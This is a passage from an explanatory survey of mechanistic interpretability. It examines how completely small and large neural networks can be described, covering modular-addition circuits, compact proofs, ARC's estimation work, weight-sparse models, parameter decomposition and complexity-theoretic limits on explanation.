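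Small gaps in the labels also compound. Suppose that explaining some behaviour requires understanding all of a hundred neurons, and each has an independent 90% chance of being understood. The chance of understanding them all is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, which is below even Hilton's figure. If the 7% of poles with two related jobs also count as understood, the chance rises to $0.97^{100}$, or nearly 5%. Neither number is an estimate, because real gaps are not independent and an explanation can still hold despite a few of them. They illustrate how a modest disagreement over what counts as one job can become a very large one over how much of a model people understand.

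Hilton's figure of 0.01% is hard to assess because researchers have no agreed unit for counting a model's inner workings. The figure looks much too low after the results of 2026 if the unit is a neuron with a usable label, but it may be too high if the unit is a behaviour that someone can trace from input to output, through attention as well as MLPs and with no error nodes.

Cammarata has conceded some of this, according to *Media Monitor*, saying that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question. Two experiments would help to narrow the gap. The first is a labelling study that inneratom-ai has announced to check the 90% figure. The second would replace every neuron's activations at once with values guessed from the neurons' descriptions, as Tigges and colleagues did for single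 neurons, and report how much compute it takes to train an equally good model. If the descriptions captured most of what the neurons do together, the altered model would be nearly as strong as the original. By the same measure, GPT-4 with its SAE was only as good as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

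## Finding how short a complete description can be in small models

Nobody can completely describe a model like GPT-4, but researchers have come much closer with networks small enough to analyse part by part. In the best cases, they have explained hundreds of thousands of weights with a few lines of trigonometry, or proved that a network is accurate without running it on every input.

### Addition on a circle

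The field's best-known success is with a network that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The network has more than 200,000 weights, but there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it saw 30% of them in training.

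The network treats addition as rotation. It gives each number $a$ an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. Counting from 0 to 113 takes the angle through exactly $k$ full turns and back to the start, so adding two angles drops any multiple of 113 automatically, much as a clock drops multiples of twelve. The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

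$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

For each possible answer $c$, with its own angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the output weights then compute

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$

This last step needs only a weighted sum, because $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ don't depend on the input. The result is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. A single value of $k$ would separate the answers poorly, since some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the results for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

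Nanda and colleagues checked this account by inspecting the weights and by intervening on the network. If it is correct, the matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the logits should contain only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. An approximation with just those ten directions was off by less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The predicted cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP's activations along each direction. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed the ten directions, and its loss halved when they removed everything else.

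They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in one frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas at once raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Nobody has yet shown anything comparable for plain-language descriptions of neurons in a large language model.

When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the sum of cosines, the loss fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the description did the task better than the network. This is strong evidence that the network uses trigonometry to solve the task. It also means that the network does something else that slightly raises the loss, which the description leaves out. The cosines explain 95% of the variation in the logits, and 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well. They have a nearly complete account of why the network gets the right answer, but a less complete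 one of its exact outputs.

Knowing the algorithm also helped the researchers explain grokking. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. They tracked the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400. The jump came when weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights during training, removed the answers the network had memorised earlier. But they could not predict when the jump would happen.

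Later work found that the algorithm is common but not universal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led to different kinds of mechanism. One-layer networks with only an MLP used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here instead of five. Other researchers proved that the trigonometric solution maximises the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, which may be why training finds it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, for which Fourier transforms are not enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add. The algorithm is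 therefore a good first guess for how a new network does modular addition, but researchers still have to check it.

### Scoring a description by the proof it allows

Running the addition network on all 12,769 pairs can confirm that it is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of exhaustive check as a baseline for measuring understanding. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than running it on every input. Shorter proofs and higher guaranteed accuracy indicate better understanding.

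"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each trained from different random starting weights to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The task has $64^4$ (16,777,216) possible inputs. Each transformer had a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47.

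Each proof establishes a statement of the form

$$\Pr[\text{the network's answer is correct}] \ge b.$$

The proof combines a calculation that produces $b$ from the network's weights with a general argument that this calculation never overstates the accuracy, whatever the weights are. The general argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

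They wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism. The table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Knowledge used | Operations (about) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost only on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |
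| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds on sums | As above | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Quadratic attention | Also that attention follows nearly a single pattern | 2 million | 31.6% |

The cubic proof works because the head's output is a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (from which the head attends) and one other. This leaves at most a few hundred thousand cases, which makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

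Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 weakens the guarantee much more. The shorter proof avoids going through every combination of three numbers by bounding different parts of the calculation separately. The combined bound can then include worst cases that no input has together, such as one where the largest number is 60 and another where it is 3. Splitting off the average effect of one part reduces this problem, which is why the better sub-cubic proof guarantees twice as much as the cruder one.

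A proof is also a stricter test than a mean ablation, because it assumes that whatever the researcher hasn't explained takes the values that would hurt performance most. The score therefore doesn't depend on a choice of ablation, unlike the percentages for the circuits in GPT-2 small. The score also seems to track faithfulness. In networks whose attention more closely followed a single pattern, proofs that assumed such a pattern gave higher guarantees for the same length, although the relationship was loose.

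Assuming the worst becomes a serious problem when small errors combine. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs. They will typically add up to about 10, but someone who can't prove anything about the signs has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention pattern, which comes from multiplying four matrices. The product is very simple, with one component about 620 times larger than the next. But when they simplified each matrix before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

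If they are right, a network can have a simple mechanism but no short proof of its accuracy. They found this problem in a one-layer network. They also tested 604 more networks on lists of other lengths, but none had an MLP, and they couldn't find a much shorter way to verify the copying step. They say the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

### Estimating instead of proving

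Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is trying to do this. The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and assume that the rest are similar. ARC wants to make "mechanistic" estimates from the network's structure, without that assumption. ARC reoriented its research in 2025 around making these estimates better than those from random sampling, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that some mechanistic method can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

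ARC tests its ideas on networks far smaller than a language model. *AlgZoo*, which it released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. ARC more or less fully understands one of these with 32 weights, but not one with 432.

The smallest of these networks has ten weights, handles lists of two numbers and makes about one mistake in 13,000. The plane of possible inputs is divided into wedges, and the network's output follows a different linear formula in each. The network is always right in most wedges, but in two of them it would always be right only if two coefficients were equal, and they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of $1/(2\pi \times 2^{11})$, which is again about one in 13,000.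 Confirming this figure by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC judges whether such an explanation is complete by counting the surprises in it, measured in bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits, because each check could have come out either way. Comparing coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits, and finding the near-equality in the other two adds about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC calls a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. The ten-weight network plausibly meets this standard. Listing wedges would not work for deep networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would become longer than the weights.

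The 432-weight network handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far, leaving out one particular number. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other neurons are densely connected, and ARC can't match them to the handmade ones, so the handmade network doesn't show how the trained one does the task. ARC also can't derive the 95.3% from the weights. For most of the larger networks in the collection, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to produce a mechanistic estimate as good as one from sampling.

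This seems at odds with the success on modular addition, where the network is about 500 times larger. Part of the difference is that modular addition has an unusually clean solution. ARC's standard is also stricter, since it requires explaining the approximation errors as well as the main mechanism.

ARC's best result so far concerns networks with random weights. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, the task is to find the average output of an MLP over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The first layer is easy. A neuron there takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero, so its average output is exactly

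$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the $w_i$ are its weights. In later layers, the sums are only approximately normal. ARC's algorithm therefore passes a description of the distribution from layer to layer, consisting of averages, variances and some higher-order corrections. It never runs the network on an input.

For a network of width $n$ and a target error $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the proofs. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the new method did better than sampling across a ten-million-fold range of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its advantage was even larger for rare events. Using as much computation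 as $N$ samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%, whereas sampling would probably never encounter the event. The new method often took longer to run in practice because ARC hadn't optimised the code for real hardware.

The method does not yet work on trained networks, so for now ARC can beat sampling mainly on untrained ones. Training can make specific high-order corrections important, and the algorithm would need "advice" about which ones to track. A researcher at ARC writes that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The weights alone may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that studying the code reveals only its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training.

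In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations very probably exist for everything a network does, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. Even complete success might not produce a description that people can read. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability", since an algorithm would find the explanations and use them to make estimates. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

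### Training a network to be readable

Other researchers change the network instead of the method of analysis. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

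The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15 (a typical probability of 86% for the right answer), fixing the removed parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely damaged performance on its task.

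The quotation-mark circuit is among the most complete descriptions of a behaviour in a language model. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark and another records its type. Much later in the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The explanation includes the attention step, which Anthropic's original circuit tracing took as given, and has no error nodes.

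Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model should close a nested list with only one bracket. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is a better test of the description than checking that it fits the examples the researchers started from.

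Gao and colleagues looked for readable algorithms in only three circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable. Isolating a circuit for one task also leaves out its links to everything else. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and components that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers acknowledge that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

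*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. This matters for completeness because an explanation of a weight is not tied to one task.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as a dense model of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also trained sparse models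 alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model's activations made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. A second example worked less well, and Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition tries to get similarly simple parts out of a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of very simple matrices,

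$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ from the activations and writes one direction $u_c$. The subcomponents sum to the original weights, so there is no separate replacement model that might compute its answers differently. The method works for attention as well as MLPs.

Many sums give the same matrix, so the researchers look for one in which the network needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given token. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more reliable and reduced the compute it needs, but still used toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the newest version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

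A second network predicts which subcomponents matter on each token. Removing the rest, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output, and the training procedure searches for the combinations that would change it most. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because it would count two subcomponents as unimportant if their effects on the output cancel out, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

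This requirement also stops the description from growing to whatever size the researcher allows. A transcoder with room for more features tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so its number of features depends partly on what the researcher chose. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, their method used 6,500 to 7,000 each time.

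In their main run, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average token needed 205. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to coordinating conjunctions. Some operated across several attention heads. For example, one head mostly attends to the previous token, but the pair of subcomponents that produces this behaviour also produces it in other heads. An explanation that treats each head as a unit, as the one for indirect objects does, could miss behaviour that is spread across heads in this way. The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

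The subcomponents reproduce the model less well as one removes more of them. With all of them in place, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With random amounts of the unneeded ones removed, it was 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training. With only the 205 or so needed subcomponents left on each token, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. That is close to the 10% for GPT-4 with its SAE, but in that case researchers replaced only one layer of a vastly larger model. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because comparing them assumes that both models used their training about equally efficiently.

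The parts also failed when Bushnaq and colleagues ran a long search for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The divergence between the resulting output probabilities and the original ones was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, by which point the model's predictions bore little resemblance to the original ones. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but with a divergence this large, some of the subcomponents classed as unneeded clearly matter in combination.

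A decomposition of this kind may not be shorter than the weights when written out in full. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, which together contain 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix. Ten thousand subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain 28 million. Any large reduction in length has to come from replacing the subcomponents' numbers with short labels, which discards detail, and from needing only about 205 subcomponents to explain any one token.

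## Asking how short an exact description of a large model could be

Some critics think any faithful description of a large model would be too long to use, however good the tools become. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they add, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

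A description could be much longer than a paragraph and still be useful, though. A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, and a long book takes up about a megabyte. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person who read English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that speed, a terabyte would take 2,000 years and a megabyte less than a day. Whether a large model's shortest exact description is closer in length to the book or to the terabyte is partly a mathematical question.

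### Counting the short descriptions

To answer it, one needs a measure of length that doesn't depend on how somebody happened to write a description down. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity. For a function $f$, this is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input:

$$K(f) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } f(x) \text{ for every } x\,\}.$$

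The definition works for strings too. A string that repeats "01" a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is low. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can compute $K$ for every function. Finding a description shows that $K$ is at most its length, but in general nobody can prove that there isn't a shorter one.

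Most functions have no short description, because there aren't enough short descriptions to go round. There is one string of zero bits, there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of strings with at most $n$ bits is therefore

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1,$$

and each can describe at most one function. Take the functions that answer yes or no to every input of 20 bits. There are 1,048,576 such inputs, so a table of the answers takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ different tables. Fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a description even 11 bits shorter than its table.

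This doesn't settle the question for a language model, because its function is not picked at random but trained on text, which is full of regularities. The size of the weight file is only an upper limit on the model's complexity, and some of the file's contents don't affect what the model does. For example, swapping two neurons in the same MLP, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. In Qwen3-32B, the order of the neurons accounts for only about 2.7 megabytes of a roughly 65-gigabyte file, so any large saving would have to come from deeper regularities. The modular-addition network had such regularities, but nobody knows how far the same is true of a large language model.

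A long weight file can have a tiny exact description that explains nothing. AlphaZero learned without any human games, so if the hardware always rounded numbers in the same way, a program containing the training code, the rules of chess and a random seed would reproduce every weight. Someone who had only this program would have to repeat the whole training to learn anything about how the network chooses a move. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls this conclusion clearly wrong and proposes measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A similar program for a language model would also have to include the training text, which is usually much longer than the weights.

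### When a simpler explanation must fail

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove what the paper calls the complexity gap theorem. The theorem treats a model $f$ and an explanation $g$ as functions from inputs to outputs. If

$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on the programming language, then $f$ and $g$ give different outputs on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. They would then be the same function, and the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$. So $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the premise.

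The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the definition of $K(f)$ as the length of the shortest exact program. It compares an explanation with that program, not with the weights, so if a terabyte of weights were redundant enough, a paragraph could describe the model exactly without violating the theorem. The theorem also doesn't show how often or how badly a simpler explanation fails, because one wrong answer among all possible texts would be enough to satisfy it.

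A model's complexity also depends on what one counts as its output. The modular-addition network's loss is so low that it must add every pair of numbers correctly. If only its answers count, the definition of modular addition describes them exactly in one line, though it doesn't explain how the network computes them. If the exact logits count as well, the description must also reproduce what the trigonometric formula misses, which makes it much longer. Much of a language model's complexity may similarly lie in the later decimal places of its probabilities, which few people would want explained.

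Rao's framework allows for approximation. Let $\kappa_f(\delta)$ be the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most $\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, this is $K(f)$, and it never increases as $\delta$ grows. If it shrinks quickly for large models, good short explanations exist despite the theorem. Rao gives an upper limit on $\kappa_f(\delta)$ for smooth functions by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and storing one value for each. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but a particular model may have a description far shorter than a list of boxes. Rao also claims a lower limit for every smooth function, but this can't be right, because a function that always outputs 5 is smooth and has a very short exact description.

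Rao concludes from these results that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The gap theorem doesn't support this, since it rules out only an error of exactly zero.

### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang also take into account how well the model performs. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed interpreter program could use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. They assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, without trying to define interpretability, and prove that a short one is impossible when the other three conditions hold.

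Suppose the right answer to a prompt $x$ is $y$. Let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to $y$, let $\ell$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to $x$, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Then

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \;\ge\; C(y \mid x) - c.$$

The first term measures how poorly the model performs. It is zero if the model gives the right answer a probability of 100% and 10 if it gives that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024. The constant $c$ is the same for all models, prompts and answers.

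The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. The model's probabilities can be calculated from the explanation, and a standard coding method then gives each possible answer a codeword of about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits, so likely answers get short ones. The explanation, the codeword and a fixed decoder together make a program that outputs $y$, and no such program can be shorter than $C(y \mid x)$. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra bits that mark where the explanation ends. If $C(y \mid x)$ is large and the model performs well, the explanation has to be long.

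The proof is correct, but the limit is weaker than it looks. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much larger than the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. Apart from the constant, the theorem therefore requires at most about a page of explanation for such an answer. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the one for any single prompt, but for answers of this length that still requires only about a page.

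The limit also disappears if the environment is complex only because it is random. Suppose the right answer is a record of 1,000 coin flips. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, but even the best possible model can only give each flip a probability of one half, so the first term is also about 1,000 bits. The explanation can then be as short as "heads and tails are equally likely". Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that randomness alone gives no limit on the explanation's length. The limit applies when the model can predict an arbitrary answer, such as a telephone number it has memorised.

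The coding argument is much stronger when applied to many questions at once. For example, a model might know the ten-digit telephone numbers of a million people. Each number contains about 33 bits, so a complete description of the model would need about 33 million bits, or four megabytes, to account for all of them. An exact description of a model can't be much shorter than all the arbitrary facts it gets right, taken together. Lillicrap and Kording made the same point informally with their facts about balloons.

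The description's minimum length also depends on what its reader already knows, because the constant $c$ includes three times the length of the interpreter program. A simple decoder adds little to $c$. But the explanation "it names the capital of the country in the question" relies on a human reader already knowing that the capital of France is Paris. A program with an educated person's knowledge would be enormous, and with a constant that large the theorem might not rule anything out.

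Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop aiming for complete faithfulness and that rules for AI should assume explanations are always incomplete. However, they analyse only perfect faithfulness and leave degrees of faithfulness to future work. They also accept that nobody can calculate how complex a language model's environment is. As evidence that it is complex, they point out that programs wrote text badly until very large models appeared.

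### The argument from expert systems

In March 2026, Cheng, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar piece of history. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. These programs did well in some narrow fields but never became a general form of AI. Cheng argues by contradiction:

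1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would completely describe its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng infers that the valuable capabilities of a language model are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

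The second step is ambiguous, because "human-readable" can apply to each rule or to the whole set. Nobody could read a billion rules, even if each one were clear. If Cheng means that a person could read the whole set, the argument applies at most to short explanations, and a long explanation could still be complete.

The more serious problem is that "expert system" changes meaning between the third and fourth steps. The third step is true if an expert system is any set of rules that a computer can follow. But in that sense the fourth step is false, because a computer runs a language model by following simple instructions, such as multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Those instructions are a set of rules exactly as capable as the model. The fourth step is true of the expert systems that people actually built, but those contained only what specialists could put into words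 and engineers had time to write down. Interpretability researchers look for rules in a trained network instead, so the failure of interviewing specialists doesn't show that this search will fail too.

Even if the contradiction held, it would show only that the rules don't cover some of the model's behaviour, not that the uncovered behaviour is the valuable part. In the modular-addition network, the explained part is the valuable one, and the rest makes the predictions slightly worse.

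Cheng also argues that rules should fail because language, logic and mathematical formulas are discrete, while a network's parameters are continuous and all affect one another. Cheng compares describing a network to copying an oil painting in mosaic, where smaller tiles make the copy closer to the painting but never identical. Another example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, who can't teach his skill as a list of rules. His best cut depends on the angle of the wrist, the gap between the bones and the force of the last stroke, which all depend on one another.

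But a short formula can describe quantities that vary continuously and depend on one another, as Newton's law of gravity does for the planets and the trigonometric identities do for the modular-addition network. A language model running on a digital computer is also not strictly continuous, since the computer stores every number with a limited number of digits. If smaller tiles always give a better copy, a description can be as accurate as anyone needs, although it may have to be very long.

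Cheng argues that AI systems couldn't do the explaining, partly because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem shows that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, but it doesn't rule out self-description. Its proof depends on arithmetic's ability to describe the system's own formulas and proofs, and programs can print their own source code. Cheng also argues that if a larger system explained the model, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But people can check an explanation without understanding the system that produced it, as Tigges and colleagues did with the neuron descriptions that their AI agents wrote.

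Decades of failure to write down the rules for recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation are still good evidence that such rules are numerous or very hard to find. Cheng does think interpretability research can find the most dangerous blind spots and explain parts of a model.

### Descriptions that are inexact or long

All three arguments concern descriptions that are correct on every input. Someone who wants to predict a model may be content with a description that is nearly right on the inputs that matter. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often arise. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to perform one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those parts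 accounted for the model's performance less well. A short description can still be useful if its author can predict where it will fail, as researchers can to some extent with the errors of sparse autoencoders.

A model may also consist of a few general rules and a very large number of stored facts. The facts would make an exact description long without making it hard to understand. If a model stored a billion facts of 50 bits each, the list would take more than twelve years to read, while the rules for using them might fit in a book. Nobody has shown that language models divide this cleanly. Lillicrap and Kording's example of Go, with its long tail of minor rules, suggests there may be no clear boundary between rules and facts.

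Nobody has to read a long description from beginning to end if it is made of parts that a reader can look up. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to measure the length of such a description. They represent a model as a diagram $D$ of parts joined by wires, and define its compositional description length as

$$L = L(D) + \sum_{f} L(f) + L_{\text{int}}.$$

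The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring, the second is the total number needed to describe each part $f$, and the third is the number needed to relate the parts to ideas people already have. An explanation is faithful only if it describes each part in enough detail to reconstruct that part to within a chosen tolerance. If the parts and the wiring are right, the behaviour of the whole follows. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest statement of the explanation is never longer than $L$, because the wiring, the parts and the method of interpreting them are enough to produce the explanation.

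Their worked example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They allow 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or wire. As a single block of 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three connected parts reduces this to 1,824 bits. The colour part still receives a signal from the animal part but doesn't use it, so that connection can be removed, saving eight weights and a wire and bringing the total to 1,744 bits. The final description is 17% shorter than the first and also clearer, because it shows that the classifier scores colour and animal separately.

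The example leaves out the third term, which is the hardest to measure because it depends on the reader. A shorter description can have parts that are harder to understand, so Gauderis and colleagues count it as an improvement only if it saves more bits than it adds in interpretation. They hope that shorter descriptions are usually easier to understand too, and connect this to a weak form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they present as a conjecture. They also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of parts with only a few inputs each. A chip made of logic gates also splits this way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the parts will be meaningful.

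Looking up parts of an exact description works well if each question concerns only a few of them, but in some large models, processing a single token requires hundreds of thousands of neurons. Lookup also doesn't help a person much in checking a claim that a model will never do something, because the claim depends on every part at once. A computer could search all the parts, but the person would then have to trust the search.

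Potts, one of the critics of Cammarata's essay, replies more generally in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) to the view that faithful explanations become too complex to be useful as systems grow. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. Biologists, Potts adds, are not discouraged by the harder task.

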